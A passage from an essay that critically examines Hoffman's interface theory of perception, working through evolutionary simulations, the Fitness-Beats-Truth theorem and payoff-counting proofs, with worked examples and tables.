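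Justin Mark changed the program so that perception could evolve too. Each square now held from 0 to 10 cans, with payoffs of 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points. The robots could not count the cans and saw only red or green. Eleven new genes set the colour for each number of cans, which allows 2¹¹ = 2,048 perceptual strategies. After 500 generations the robots were skilled foragers, and all of them used one of two strategies. Some saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans as red and the rest as green, and the others saw the colours reversed. The two strategies work equally well, so which one evolves is a matter of chance.

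In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark describe the same result with water in place of cans. They also ran a version that penalized a robot for each direction in which it could see. As the penalty increased, the robots evolved to look in fewer directions.

Mark's simulation probably included some truthful strategies from the start. With two colours, a strategy preserves order if a single boundary separates the colours, and 20 of the 2,048 strategies do this. If Mark kept Mitchell's population of 200, about two robots in the first generation would have had one. Hoffman and colleagues add that a slightly larger case, with 30 genes and 10 colours, would have 10³⁰ strategies, and a truthful one would probably never appear. But any particular interface strategy would be just as unlikely to appear at random. Either sort has to evolve step by step, and whether a truthful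 one evolves depends on the payoffs.

### Did the truthful creature get bad colours?

The psychologist John Hummel, who accused the theory of solipsism on the Psychonomic Society's website, also criticised the simulations. He pointed out that the boundary between the truthful creature's yellow and green falls exactly at the best amount of water, so it can't see the differences that matter most. He thought the creature could do as well as its rival if the colours moved half a bar to the right, so that yellow was centred on 50 units.

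Hummel's remedy doesn't work in the water example. With two random territories and the same bell curve, the shifted colours also earn about 64 points, because they make yellow clearer but red vaguer. An arrangement with one colour for everything from 30 to 70 units earns about 66. So Hummel was right that the placement of the colours matters, but the interface creature still earns slightly more.

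As a simpler check, suppose one of Mark's robots compares two random squares and picks the one whose colour has the higher average payoff, or picks at random if the colours match. Under the evolved strategy, the better colour covers seven of the eleven possible numbers of cans and is worth 46/7 = 6.57 points on average, while the other colour is worth 0.5. The chance that at least one of the two squares has the better colour is 1 − (4/11)², or about 87%. The robot therefore earns 0.87 × 6.57 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 5.77 points on average. The first column of figures in this table shows the same calculation for other strategies, and the remaining columns show the results with different payoffs.

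| What the robot can tell apart | Payoff peaks at 5 cans | Payoff peaks at 8 cans | One point per can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 4.36 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0–5 from 6–10 | 4.62 | 5.82 | 6.36 |
| 0–2 from 3–10 | 5.19 | 5.09 | 6.09 |
| 0, 1, 9, 10 from the rest (evolved) | 5.77 | 4.09 | 5.00 |
| 3–7 from the rest | 6.02 | 4.09 | 5.00 |
| Every number of cans | 6.40 | 6.15 | 6.82 |

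Hoffman and colleagues use the split between 0–5 and 6–10 as their example of a truthful strategy, and they write that it would give a robot no information about payoffs. That is slightly wrong, since the two colours are worth 4.83 and 3.80 points on average, but the information helps the robot little. The best split that preserves order, between 0–2 and 3–10, earns 5.19, which closes about half of the gap between the original split's 4.62 and the evolved strategy's 5.77. The rest of the gap is due to the requirement to preserve order.

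The evolved strategy isn't the best one for this choice, since separating 3–7 from the rest earns 6.02. The robots in the simulation had a different task, clearing a whole grid in 200 actions, so a three-point square was probably worth picking up on the way.

In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied that Hummel had missed the purpose of the four-colour example. If all amounts of water are equally common, bands of equal width give the best estimate of the amount, so moving them towards the payoff makes perception less truthful. They are right about the estimate, since Hummel's shift raises the typical error from about 7 units to about 8.5. But the interface creature's error is 29 units, so a creature with shifted colours gives up only a little accuracy for fitness and still knows a great deal about the water. The reply shows that selection pulls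 perception away from the most accurate possible description, but not that it pulls perception all the way to an interface.

Hummel also complained that the simulations confuse perception with action, because what a creature sees determines what it does. Singh and Prakash answered that the games assume the best possible decision for each percept, and that the robots evolved their actions together with their colours. This is a good answer. The figures in the table also assume that every robot prefers the colour with the higher payoff, and the evolved strategy still wins when the payoff peaks at five cans.

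His objection about changing payoffs is stronger. The best amount might be 50 units today and 75 tomorrow, and a creature that sees the order of the amounts only has to learn a new preference. The table shows the same effect. If the payoff curve moves by three cans, so that eight is best, the split between 0–5 and 6–10 earns 5.82 points, while the evolved strategy earns 4.09, barely more than a random choice. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, argue similarly that the 2010 games neglect environmental change. In their models, environmental change favours a partly realistic perceiver even over a rival that uses the same number of bits.

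Singh and Prakash see no reason in principle why an interface could not adapt to new payoffs as quickly as truthful perception. It could, if the creature could quickly regroup its percepts. But a robot that sees one can and nine cans as the same colour cannot tell them apart when nine becomes a good number. For it to adapt, its eyes or some other stage before the colours would have to register the difference all along, and that stage would preserve more of the world's structure than the colours do. A creature with several goals at once faces a similar problem.

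### When truth survives

Hoffman and colleagues admit that realists have a chance against interface strategies in one case, when the payoff always rises, or always falls, as the quantity rises. A creature that tracks the quantity then also tracks the payoff. In the last column of the table, for example, every can is worth one point. The split between 0–5 and 6–10 earns 6.36 points, while the evolved strategy earns 5.00, the same as a random choice.

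Hoffman and his colleagues say that realists have a chance only when payoff steadily rises or falls with the amount of a resource, but in their own 2010 figures truth also wins with a bell-shaped payoff when gathering information takes little energy. They consider steady payoffs rare, partly on mathematical grounds and partly because bodies must keep things like salt and water in balance. However, a creature meets only some of the possible amounts. For a desert animal that never finds too much water, more is always better. How often truth survives therefore depends on the conditions in which animals live, which the simulations don't measure.

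In Scientific American's *Did Humans Evolve to See Things as They Really Are?*, the writer Michael Shermer asked for a test outside the computer of whether most animals' senses produce icons that resemble reality or distort it. Even the computer results are hard to check. Shtraukh-Adamsky and his co-authors originally set out to reproduce some of the early simulations, but reported in November 2026 that they had found no single package of code sufficient to do so exactly. This applies only to the older work, since critics of the theory have published code and data for later simulations. The payoffs in the 2010 article and the rules of Mark's robots are detailed enough for others to recalculate particular cases, but not to rerun the 500 generations as Mark ran them.

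## What do the theorems prove?

A simulation covers only the worlds and payoffs that a programmer thinks of. Hoffman and his co-authors wanted general results, so in 2020 they published two articles of mathematical proofs. One contains the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, which compares two ways of choosing between territories that a creature perceives imperfectly. The other contains four theorems on how rarely payoff functions preserve the structure of the world.

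### Two ways of choosing

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues imagine creatures that compete for territories, as in the simulations. Each creature must choose one of several territories, which it knows only through its percepts. It has a prior over the world states W, a possibly noisy perceptual map p: W → X, and a payoff function f.

From the prior and the perceptual map, Bayes' theorem yields P(w | x), the probability that a territory that looks like x is in state w. Both competing strategies use these probabilities. The truth strategy finds the likeliest world state for each percept, looks up the payoff of that state, and chooses the percept with the highest result. The fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could lie behind a percept, weighting each by its probability:

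F(x) = Σ P(w | x) × f(w)

It then chooses the percept with the highest average.

Suppose that one territory looks like A and another looks like B, and that two world states could lie behind each percept.

| Percept | Likelier state (60%) | Other state (40%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 0 points | 3.0 |
| B | 4 points | 10 points | 6.4 |

The truth strategy compares the two likelier states and chooses A, because 5 is more than 4. It earns 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 points on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses B and earns 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. The truth strategy makes the best single guess about the state and is right six times in ten, but it does badly because it ignores the other four times, when B is worth far more than A.

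Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 points. The 20-point food has a prior probability of 1/7, and the other two have 3/7 each. The creature has two percepts, and each food can produce either of them. The 20-point food has a probability of 1/13 given one percept and 1/5 given the other, so it is never the most likely food. A creature using the truth strategy counts only the points of the most likely food for each percept, so it ignores the 20 points. It therefore chooses a percept worth 5 points on average over one worth 6.6.

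### Why the fitness-only strategy wins

Call the truth strategy's choice x_T and the fitness-only strategy's choice x_F. Since x_F is by definition the percept with the highest average payoff,

F(x_T) ≤ F(x_F)

This inequality is the core of the proof. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the basic result is circular, because evolution favours whatever improves fitness. The objection is fair when applied to the inequality, which would hold whether or not the losing strategy was about truth. The fitness-only strategy would do at least as well as any other rule for choosing between the same percepts, including a rule that always took the territory on the left.

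The rest of the proof puts the inequality into an evolutionary game. If two creatures want the same territory, each has an even chance of getting it, and the other takes its second choice. With one A territory and one B territory, the average payoffs are:

| | Against fitness-only | Against truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-only earns | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Truth earns | 3.0 | 4.7 |

When two fitness-only creatures meet, both want B, so each gets 6.4 half the time and 3 the other half. When two truth creatures meet, both want A, and the one that doesn't get it earns more. When the two kinds meet, each gets the territory it prefers. The fitness-only strategy earns more against either opponent, so in an infinite population it drives the truth strategy to extinction.

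In a finite population, a worse strategy can take over by luck. Prakash and colleagues show that selection still favours the fitness-only strategy if the population is large enough, but they add that the necessary size has no upper limit. That size depends on the payoffs, and a small advantage may require a very large population.

### How often does it win?

If both strategies prefer the same territory, the proof doesn't guarantee a strict win for either. Prakash and colleagues therefore estimate how often their preferences differ. They conclude that, over all possible payoff functions and priors, the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates is at least

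(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of percepts. This is one third for four percepts, 80% for 11 and 98% for 101, and it approaches certainty as the number grows.

The argument for this bound starts from the n ways the two strategies can choose the same one of n percepts. Prakash and colleagues divide n by the number of ways of pairing territories, n(n − 1)/2, which gives 2/(n − 1) as the probability of a match. But those pairs are all of different territories, so they don't include the n matches. With two percepts, the formula gives a probability of 2, which is impossible. The correct count for two independent choices is n matches among n² combinations, or 1/n. With 11 percepts, the strategies would then differ about 91% of the time, so on this assumption the published bound is weaker than it could be.

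However, the choices are not independent, because both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. If every world state has its own percept, the creature always knows which state it faces. The payoff of the most likely state is then the average payoff, so the two strategies make the same choice no matter how many percepts there are. The bound therefore requires many world states to share each percept. The general model meets this condition by combining a continuous world with a finite set of percepts.

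Having more percepts also need not make the truth strategy meaningfully worse. Suppose a creature sees water to the nearest unit, and the payoff changes smoothly with the amount. All the amounts behind one percept then have nearly the same payoff, so the payoff of the most likely amount is close to the average. As the percepts become finer, the difference between the two strategies' payoffs shrinks towards zero. The proof does not account for this effect because it allows any payoff function, including one that "need not even be continuous anywhere".

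### Does the theorem compare ways of perceiving?

Hoffman's thesis is about the map from world states to percepts, which he thinks preserves almost none of the world's structure. In the theorem, both strategies have the same perceptual map and the same probabilities, and they differ only in how they choose. The winner's percepts therefore preserve the order of the amounts of water whenever the shared map does, and the "truth" strategy's percepts scramble the order whenever the map does. The theorem shows that a creature does better by using everything it knows about a territory than by acting on its single best guess. It can't show that selection favours one perceptual map over another.

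A comparison of ways of perceiving would have to vary the percepts. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues vary them in an example with four world states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the task is to name the left-hand digit. A creature that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 always answers correctly. A creature that merges only 00 and 10 keeps more information on average, 1.5 bits instead of 1, but can answer correctly only three times in four. Each creature uses the best rule available to it, so the difference comes from the percepts. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* also compares the perceptual maps themselves, and describes the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem as a result about maps tuned to fitness and maps faithful to the world. That description fits the earlier simulations better than it fits the proof.

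Perceiving and deciding are also easy to confuse in real cases. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls an example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal perceives a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away and survives more often as a result. But an animal that saw the distance correctly and fled sooner would be just as safe, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching when they ran. If the first animal saw every distance as a third shorter, its percepts would still preserve the order of the distances.

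Prakash and colleagues have two answers. One is built into their definition of a perceptual strategy, which combines two maps. The first map produces percepts, and the second re-orders them from best to worst. The truth strategy ranks them by the most likely state, and the fitness-only strategy ranks them by average payoff. This definition makes the ranking part of perception, but re-ordering doesn't change which world states share a percept. In the example with A and B, both creatures distinguish the same territories but prefer different ones.

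Their more important answer is that the shared model comes from their opponents. They needed a common framework in which the two strategies could compete directly, so they used one from Bayesian vision science, though they don't accept it themselves. In their view, perceptual inference happens within a space of perceptual representations that need not match the structure of the world, and it is a mistake to treat that space as the world. The abstract of the published article, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), accordingly presents the result as what follows if perceiving means working out how the world really is. On this reading, the theorem is meant to show that the standard view fails on its own terms, since a creature that tries to estimate the true state of the world will lose to one that doesn't try.

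This argument works against a theory on which perception delivers only the most probable scene, but many Bayesian accounts are not like that. Prakash and colleagues themselves point out that choosing the likeliest state makes sense only if all errors are equally bad, and that other assumptions lead to other estimates, such as the average of the possible states. The usual rule in Bayesian decision theory is to choose the action with the best average consequences over all the possible states, and the fitness-only strategy follows this rule. Prakash and colleagues distinguish the two on the grounds that a loss in Bayesian theory depends on the observer's estimate, while fitness does not. But a loss can also depend on an action, such as entering territory B, and then it is a payoff with the sign reversed. Hoffman and Singh (2012) had already reinterpreted Bayesian decision theory in this way,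 as evaluating expected fitness rather than estimating truth. Someone who believes in accurate perception can therefore accept the theorem and adopt the winning strategy, holding that perception supplies the probabilities of the world states and that the creature combines them with its payoffs when it decides.

Hoffman can reply that the winning creature doesn't need such probabilities, only the average payoff of each percept, which it can get from inherited preferences or from trial and error. This is correct when payoffs are stable, and it agrees with his account of how a creature can act in a world it does not know. But Prakash and colleagues also say that the theorem holds when payoffs change, because at any moment both strategies face the same payoff function. Suppose the 10-point state behind percept B becomes worthless, so that the average payoff of B falls to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points.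 A creature that knows the probabilities of the states switches to A as soon as it learns of the change. A creature that has stored only the number 6.4 keeps choosing B and earns less than the truth strategy's 3 points until it learns better. In a changing world, the fitness-only strategy is guaranteed its advantage only if the creature keeps its averages up to date, and the quickest way to do that is to know the probabilities of the world states.

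The theorem also deals with a simple kind of choice, in which a creature picks one item from a short list and receives a payoff. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) distinguishes problems that an animal can solve with shortcuts from problems that require a truthful internal model, and puts vision in the second group: "Here, fitness needs truth." A bee steering between branches, for example, has to choose a long series of movements whose results depend on where the branches are. The theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut for this too, but a proof about picking territories doesn't provide one.

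### Payoffs that lose the order of the world

In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), Prakash, Fields and colleagues leave out the truth strategy and make no assumptions about how creatures perceive or decide. They ask when a payoff function preserves the structure of the world because, they argue, selection works only through payoffs and can't favour perceiving a structure that payoffs don't preserve.

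Prakash and colleagues illustrate this with a creature called a kritre, which sees only light grey and dark grey and fares like the creature searching for water. If more food is always better, it does best to see large amounts as light grey and small ones as dark grey. If a medium amount is best, it does better to see medium amounts as light grey and the rest as dark grey. Prakash and colleagues think a medium amount is often best. By their figures, humans need air with 19.5% to 23.5% oxygen, and blood glucose and ultraviolet light also have a best range.

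They count payoff functions to find out how common it is in general. Suppose the world has n ordered states, such as n amounts of water, and there are m possible payoffs. Each state can have any of the m payoffs, so there are mⁿ payoff functions. To count the functions whose payoff never falls as the amount rises, line up the n states and insert m − 1 dividers. The states before the first divider get the lowest payoff, those between the first and second get the next lowest, and so on. Each arrangement gives one such function, and the number of arrangements is the number of ways to choose n places for the states among n + m − 1 places, written C(n + m − 1, n). With four states and four payoffs, this is C(7, 4) = 35 of the 4⁴ = 256 functions.

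The published count differs in two ways. Prakash and colleagues also accept functions that never rise, since a reversed order is still an order. They consider only "admissible" payoff functions, which give the highest payoff to at least one state, because otherwise no creature could earn the maximum. Their count is 2 × C(n + m − 2, m − 1) out of mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ admissible functions.

| States and payoffs | Functions that never fall | The authors' count |
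|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 35 of 256 (14%) | 40 of 175 (23%) |
| 7 and 7 | 1,716 of 823,543 (0.2%) | 1,848 of 543,607 (0.3%) |
| 11 and 11 | 352,716 of 285 billion (about 1.2 in a million) | 369,512 of 185 billion (about 2 in a million) |

The formula double-counts the flat function that gives every state the highest payoff, so the exact number in the first row is 39. On either count, the share of payoff functions that preserve order goes to zero as the number of states grows, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that the probability of perceiving order truthfully is zero.

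### Symmetry, rotation and probability

The other three theorems have the same form. One concerns permutations, the ways of reshuffling a set of objects, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A payoff function preserves this structure if every reshuffling of the world states corresponds to a consistent reshuffling of the payoffs. Only functions that give every state a different payoff, or every state the same payoff, meet this condition. By the paper's count, there are 2n + n! such functions for n states and n payoffs, which is about one admissible function in 1,800 when there are ten states.

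Most payoff functions fail the test because different states can be equally good for a creature, which nobody disputes. The theorem doesn't address whether the two wings of a butterfly really match. Hoffman and colleagues have a separate theorem about symmetries that perception might impose on the world.

The theorem on cyclic groups concerns structures that return to their starting point, such as the positions of a rotating dial. For a dial with 12 positions and 12 possible payoffs, only 12 of the nearly six trillion admissible functions preserve the structure. To preserve it, the payoffs must also combine like hours on a clock, so if seven steps of the dial are worth 7 and eight steps are worth 8, fifteen steps must be worth 3. Fitness doesn't start again from zero when it reaches a maximum, so a payoff function could hardly be expected to meet this condition. Even a creature that saw the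 dial's position accurately might get payoffs that don't combine this way.

The last theorem concerns measurable structures, which specify the events in a world that have probabilities. Suppose the world's states are the outcomes of two coin tosses, HH, HT, TH and TT, and only the result of the first toss counts as an event. A payoff function is measurable if each of its payoffs corresponds to an event in the world, so here it must give HH and HT the same payoff, and likewise TH and TT. If there are four possible payoffs, each counted as an event of its own, only 16 of the 256 payoff functions are measurable. Prakash and colleagues show that, for most measurable structures, the share of payoff functions that are measurable goes to zero as the number of states grows. They exclude the case in which every single state counts as an event, because then every payoff function is measurable, but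 that is the usual case for a finite world.

This theorem also causes a problem for Hoffman. The paper concludes that the probabilities of events in our experience are not informative about the probabilities of events in the world. But the interface theory's only structural requirement is that a perceptual strategy be measurable. If percepts lose every structure that payoffs lose, they lose measurable structure too, so most creatures don't even have interface strategies. If percepts can keep this structure although payoffs lose it, they might also keep order.

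### From payoffs to percepts

The argument therefore depends on the step from payoffs to percepts. Prakash and colleagues write that whether a payoff function preserves a structure determines whether it can support truthful experience of that structure. Their kritre example makes this plausible because the kritre sees only two shades. If it saw a third, so that small amounts looked dark grey, medium amounts mid-grey and large amounts light grey, it could feed wherever it saw mid-grey. It would do exactly as well as the kritre with scrambled colours, and its percepts would keep the amounts in order.

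The same remedy works for any payoff function with a single peak. If an interface creature sorts amounts by payoff into four colours, the colour for the best payoffs covers one continuous range of amounts, and each of the others covers at most two, one on each side of the peak. A truthful creature with seven colours ordered by amount can make all the same distinctions and also tell which side of the peak it is on. In general, matching an interface with k colours takes at most 2k − 1 ordered colours, which is less than one extra bit of information per look. Whether selection favours the truthful creature then depends on whether the extra information increases fitness more than the burden of perceiving it reduces fitness, and the theorems include neither quantity.

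Sometimes a truthful creature needs no extra colours to do as well as any other. The robots described earlier see only red or green and choose between two random squares, each with 0 to 10 cans. If their payoff peaks at eight cans and falls at nine and ten, the payoff function doesn't preserve order. Yet none of the 2,048 ways of assigning the two colours earns more than using one for 0–5 cans and the other for 6–10, which does preserve order. In this case selection would favour a truthful map although the payoff function doesn't preserve structure.

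A critical blog post with the same title as Hoffman's book, *The Case Against Reality*, raises a different objection to the step. It argues that fitness is an aspect of reality, so a creature that perceives payoffs perceives something true, and Hoffman and his colleagues have only labelled one part of the world "truth" and another "fitness". It is a fact about a given creature that 50 units of water will keep it alive, but Hoffman's opponents make the stronger claim that we see the shapes and sizes of things as they are independently of us. Prakash and colleagues also deny that percepts are truthful about payoffs, because selection only has to find strategies good enough to beat the competition, and a simple rule of thumb may be enough. That answers the blog post, but it also weakens the theorems. If percepts need not follow payoffs closely, the structure of payoffs does not determine the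 structure of percepts.

### Does nature draw payoff functions at random?

The argument gets from a count to a probability by giving every possible payoff function the same weight, as if nature drew one at random. Critics object that real payoffs are not random, since a body that does well with 50 units of water will do almost as well with 51.

The count that makes truthful perception improbable also makes improbable the payoffs that Hoffman and his co-authors put forward as typical. With four states and four payoffs, 130 of the 256 possible functions have a single peak, including those that only rise or only fall. With 11 states and 11 payoffs, about 51 million of 285 billion do, or one in about 5,600. A typical function drawn at random jumps up and down, so that squares with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cans might be worth 3, 9, 0, 7, 1 and 10 points. The bell curve that Hoffman and his co-authors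 use throughout their work is more probable on this count than a steady rise, but it is still very improbable, and so are their real examples, oxygen and blood glucose.

The difference matters because jagged payoffs greatly increase the information a creature needs to perceive the truth. If payoffs have a single peak, a creature can keep the amounts in order with less than one extra bit. It would need nearly as many colours as there are amounts to do this if payoffs jumped at every step. When payoffs are smooth, even a creature tuned to fitness preserves some information about the amounts, since neighbouring amounts will usually look the same or similar.

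Prakash and colleagues anticipate the objection. They call equal weighting "the canonical unbiased measure on finite sets of payoff functions", and they say that anyone who proposes other weights must explain why the logic of natural selection requires them. They believe that "this burden cannot be met". Any restriction must also avoid circularity. If we say that payoffs change smoothly because we have seen that they do, we rely on the accuracy of the senses we are trying to defend. This is a strong reply to the traditional evolutionary argument, which is meant to show from natural selection alone that our senses are accurate. If that argument depends on an assumption about which payoffs occur, its defenders should state the assumption and support it.

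But equal weighting is an assumption too. It makes each state's payoff independent of every other state's, however similar the states are, so the result depends on how finely we divide the world. Suppose a creature's payoff rises steadily with the amount of water. It does so whether we divide the water into four amounts or four thousand, but the probability that equal weighting gives to a steady rise falls from 14% to almost zero as the division gets finer. Letting the number of states go to infinity, as the theorems do, makes this worse, because neighbouring states become more alike while equal weighting still makes their payoffs independent.

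Hoffman could answer that the smoothness is in our percepts. If selection shaped percepts to follow payoffs, payoffs will look smooth to us even if they are jagged in relation to the world. This reply is consistent with his theory and blocks any quick appeal to experience, but it doesn't support equal weighting. If we can't tell how payoffs are related to the states of the world, we have no more reason to think them random than to think them smooth. We should then conclude that we don't know how probable truthful perception is, whereas Hoffman and his co-authors conclude that it almost surely doesn't occur.

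Weights could also come from ecology. Dalla Riva weights each payoff function by how often an animal faces it and how much depends on it. A bird of prey would then see movement finely and the textures of still objects poorly. Researchers would still have to measure the weights, so the charge of circularity remains, but the answer would depend on how animals live and not on how many functions are mathematically possible. Dalla Riva also treats both the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem and the 2020 count as results about creatures with a single task, which may not hold for creatures with many.

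Prakash and colleagues also consider the objection that many payoff functions might nearly preserve the world's structure, making percepts roughly true. They reply that such functions will also be close to countless structures that the world does not have, and that selection would not favour the real one. But a percept can be close to the truth and also close to many falsehoods. A slightly inaccurate map of a coastline is also close to the maps of countless coastlines that don't exist, and sailors can still use it to find the harbour. Percepts that nearly preserved the order of the amounts of water would be false in the theorems' strict sense, but they would still usually tell a creature which of two pools held more.

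## Does the result hold for creatures with many goals?

Mark's robots only collected cans, and the theorems also consider one payoff function at a time. Real animals have many goals and use the same eyes for most of them. In 2012 Hoffman and Manish Singh discussed a creature whose percepts serve several payoff functions. They saw "no principled reason why" tuning its perception to payoffs should also make that perception truthful, but they left the question open until someone developed detailed models. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and two other Yale psychologists wrote that Hoffman's group had not gone on to develop such models, and they built some themselves.

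Their example is a frog that lays its eggs in pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty, so an interface tuned to egg-laying would show very fresh and very salty pools in the same colour. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. A frog that can't tell the freshest pools from the saltiest will often look for food in the wrong place.

### Too little or too much

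Barton Anderson's 2015 objection about balance leads to the same problem. In a passage that Dalla Riva quotes, Anderson complains that Hoffman and his colleagues considered adaptation only over evolutionary time. An animal must also adjust its behaviour during its own life to keep its salt, water and temperature within limits. Anderson thought its perception therefore "needs to track resources monotonically", meaning that more of a resource always produces a higher-ranked percept.

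The trial and error that Hoffman's group proposed in reply works well enough when the animal has one thing to balance. But suppose it must balance both salt and water, and its percepts reflect only how well it is doing overall. A salty, watery meal might correct one level and upset the other by the same amount. The animal would then feel no better or worse and learn nothing from the trial.

Anderson's objection shows why a creature might need to perceive certain differences, however, not why its perceptions would need to preserve order. To act correctly at once, the animal only has to perceive too little salt and too much salt differently. If too little looks purple and too much looks orange, it can learn to eat salt when it sees purple, and neither colour has to rank above the other.

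### From one task to 2,000

Berke and colleagues modelled their simulations closely on Mark's, using details that Hoffman, Mark and Singh had shared with them. Each creature sees 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green, and its genes fix the colour of each amount. In each round it faces between two and 11 different amounts and knows which payoff function applies. It works out which colour is worth more on average under that function and takes an item of that colour. After 100 rounds, the 1,000 creatures in the population leave offspring in proportion to their total payoffs. Each of an offspring's 11 colours has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching.

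Each payoff function had one peak, with its position and sharpness drawn at random. The psychologists discarded functions that only rose or only fell, because truthful perception wins easily with those. They varied the number of payoff functions across nine values, from one to 2,000, and ran each condition 1,000 times, with 1,500 generations per run. They counted a strategy as veridical if a single boundary separated the red amounts from the green ones.

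With one payoff function, a veridical strategy was the most common in only 8% of runs, which largely agrees with Mark's result. In most of those runs the boundary was off-centre, for instance between the third and fourth amounts, because the best payoffs happened to lie towards one end. A veridical strategy was the most common in 12% of runs with five payoff functions, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000.

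In the condition with 2,000 functions, 82% of the final creatures drew the boundary in the middle, with five amounts on one side and six on the other. Another 11% did almost the same but gave the amount at one end of the range the wrong colour. Veridical strategies prevailed even though they make up only about 1% of the 2,048 possible strategies and a mutation is much more likely to break one than to create one.

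A creature doesn't need 2,000 goals for veridical strategies to win, as long as its goals differ enough. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used two payoff functions and varied how much the areas under the two curves overlapped. When the curves were almost identical, interface strategies won 90% of the runs. Veridical strategies won 91% when the overlap was about a half, and every run when it was about a tenth.

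The robots from the earlier payoff calculations show why. They see two colours and choose between two random squares, each holding 0 to 10 cans. Suppose a robot knows its current goal and, if it has two goals, spends half its time on each. The table compares the best strategy that preserves order with the best of all 2,048 strategies.

| Payoffs peak at | Best order-preserving strategy earns | Best strategy of any kind earns |
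|---|---|---|
| 5 cans | 5.19 | 6.02 |
| 5 cans for one goal, 8 for the other | 5.34 | 5.36 |
| 2 cans for one goal, 8 for the other | 5.77 | 5.77 |

When the robot has one goal, having to preserve order lowers its score by 0.83 points. Adding a second, similar goal almost removes this loss. When the goals peak at two and eight cans, a robot that sees only two colours does best by separating the low numbers from the high ones, so the strategy best tuned to its payoffs is also truthful.

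This answers an earlier reply to critics, in which Singh and Prakash wrote that no kind of veridical perception can compete with interface perceptions "sufficiently tuned to fitness". The winners in the simulations with many goals are tuned to fitness as closely as two colours allow, and most of them are veridical. Hoffman's definitions permit this, because an interface strategy may happen to preserve the world's structure, but his theory depends on such cases being vanishingly rare.

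However, Berke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is, after all". Their creatures do preserve the order of amounts where Hoffman's theory predicts that they would lose it, but they can tell only whether an amount is in the lower or upper half of one scale.

### Perception that stays the same when the goal changes

The colours in these simulations never depend on the creature's current goal. Psychologists call this cognitive impenetrability, meaning that what we want or believe cannot change what we see. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you measure them. Similarly, a stick looks much the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it.

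The result depends on the assumption that the frog uses the same interface for all its goals. If pools looked one colour to the frog when it was laying eggs and another when it was hunting, it could have a separate interface for each goal, and each could be as untruthful as those in the single-task simulations.

The evidence for the assumption that perception doesn't change with goals is good but disputed. In 1999 Mukul Bhalla and Dennis Proffitt reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. Ten years later, Frank Durgin and his colleagues gave people a different explanation for the backpack, and the effect disappeared. Their result suggests that the original participants had guessed what the experimenters expected. Berke and colleagues, who include Brian Scholl, think similar mistakes explain hundreds of other reports that goals change perception, and Scholl co-wrote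 a long review that argues this. But they accept that the question is controversial, and they claim only that if perception doesn't change with goals, Hoffman cannot appeal to switching interfaces.

The assumption also seems to fit some experiences better than others. A plate keeps its shape and colour through a meal, while the food on it becomes less appealing as we fill up. Pleasantness, unlike shape, may therefore depend on our current needs. Such partial changes weaken the argument but don't defeat it. Dalla Riva treats a creature that can partly adjust its perception as one with fewer effective goals, so selection would preserve fewer distinctions.

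Even a creature with one fixed goal can come under similar pressure if the best amount changes over time. The 2021 models by Adriano Angelucci and his colleagues favoured partly realistic perceivers in changing environments. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, a later article by Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, again adds environmental change to Hoffman's model, which shifts the prediction towards organisms whose visual representations are at least partly accurate. *The case against The case against reality*, a 2026 article by J. Mattes in *Biological Theory*, also deals with changing environments. According to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, it uses the published code and data from the Yale simulations.

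Dalla Riva ran a simulation with 11 world states and two percepts, as in the Yale simulations, but drew new tasks in each generation. Populations that faced one task per generation ended up with about the same average error as populations that faced 1,000, although they evolved much more erratically. If the task keeps changing, a lineage meets many goals even when each animal has only one.

### Which distinctions survive

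In March 2026, Dalla Riva published a proof to go with the Yale simulations. In his model, a creature has a fixed map from world states to percepts and a range of tasks. Each task assigns a value to every state, and the creature must estimate that value from its percept. Its best estimate is the average value of the states that produce the percept. Its risk is the average squared error of these estimates, and its fitness falls in proportion to its risk.

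The risk depends only on which states share a percept. Dalla Riva's formula, with each pair of states counted once, is:

R = Σ [P(w) × P(v) / P(x)] × D(w, v)

The sum runs over every pair of states w and v that give the creature the same percept, x. P(w), P(v) and P(x) are the probabilities of the two states and of the percept. D(w, v) is the squared difference between the two states' values in a task, averaged over the creature's tasks, with more weight on tasks that are more frequent or more important.

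Suppose that the frog meets four equally common kinds of pool and spends half its time laying eggs and half looking for food.

| Pool | Value for eggs | Value for food |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 10 |
| Slightly salty | 10 | 6 |
| Fairly salty | 10 | 2 |
| Very salty | 0 | 0 |

The two middle pools are equally good for eggs and differ by 4 points for food, so D = (0² + 4²)/2 = 8. The fresh and very salty pools are equally bad for eggs and differ by 10 points for food, so D = (0² + 10²)/2 = 50.

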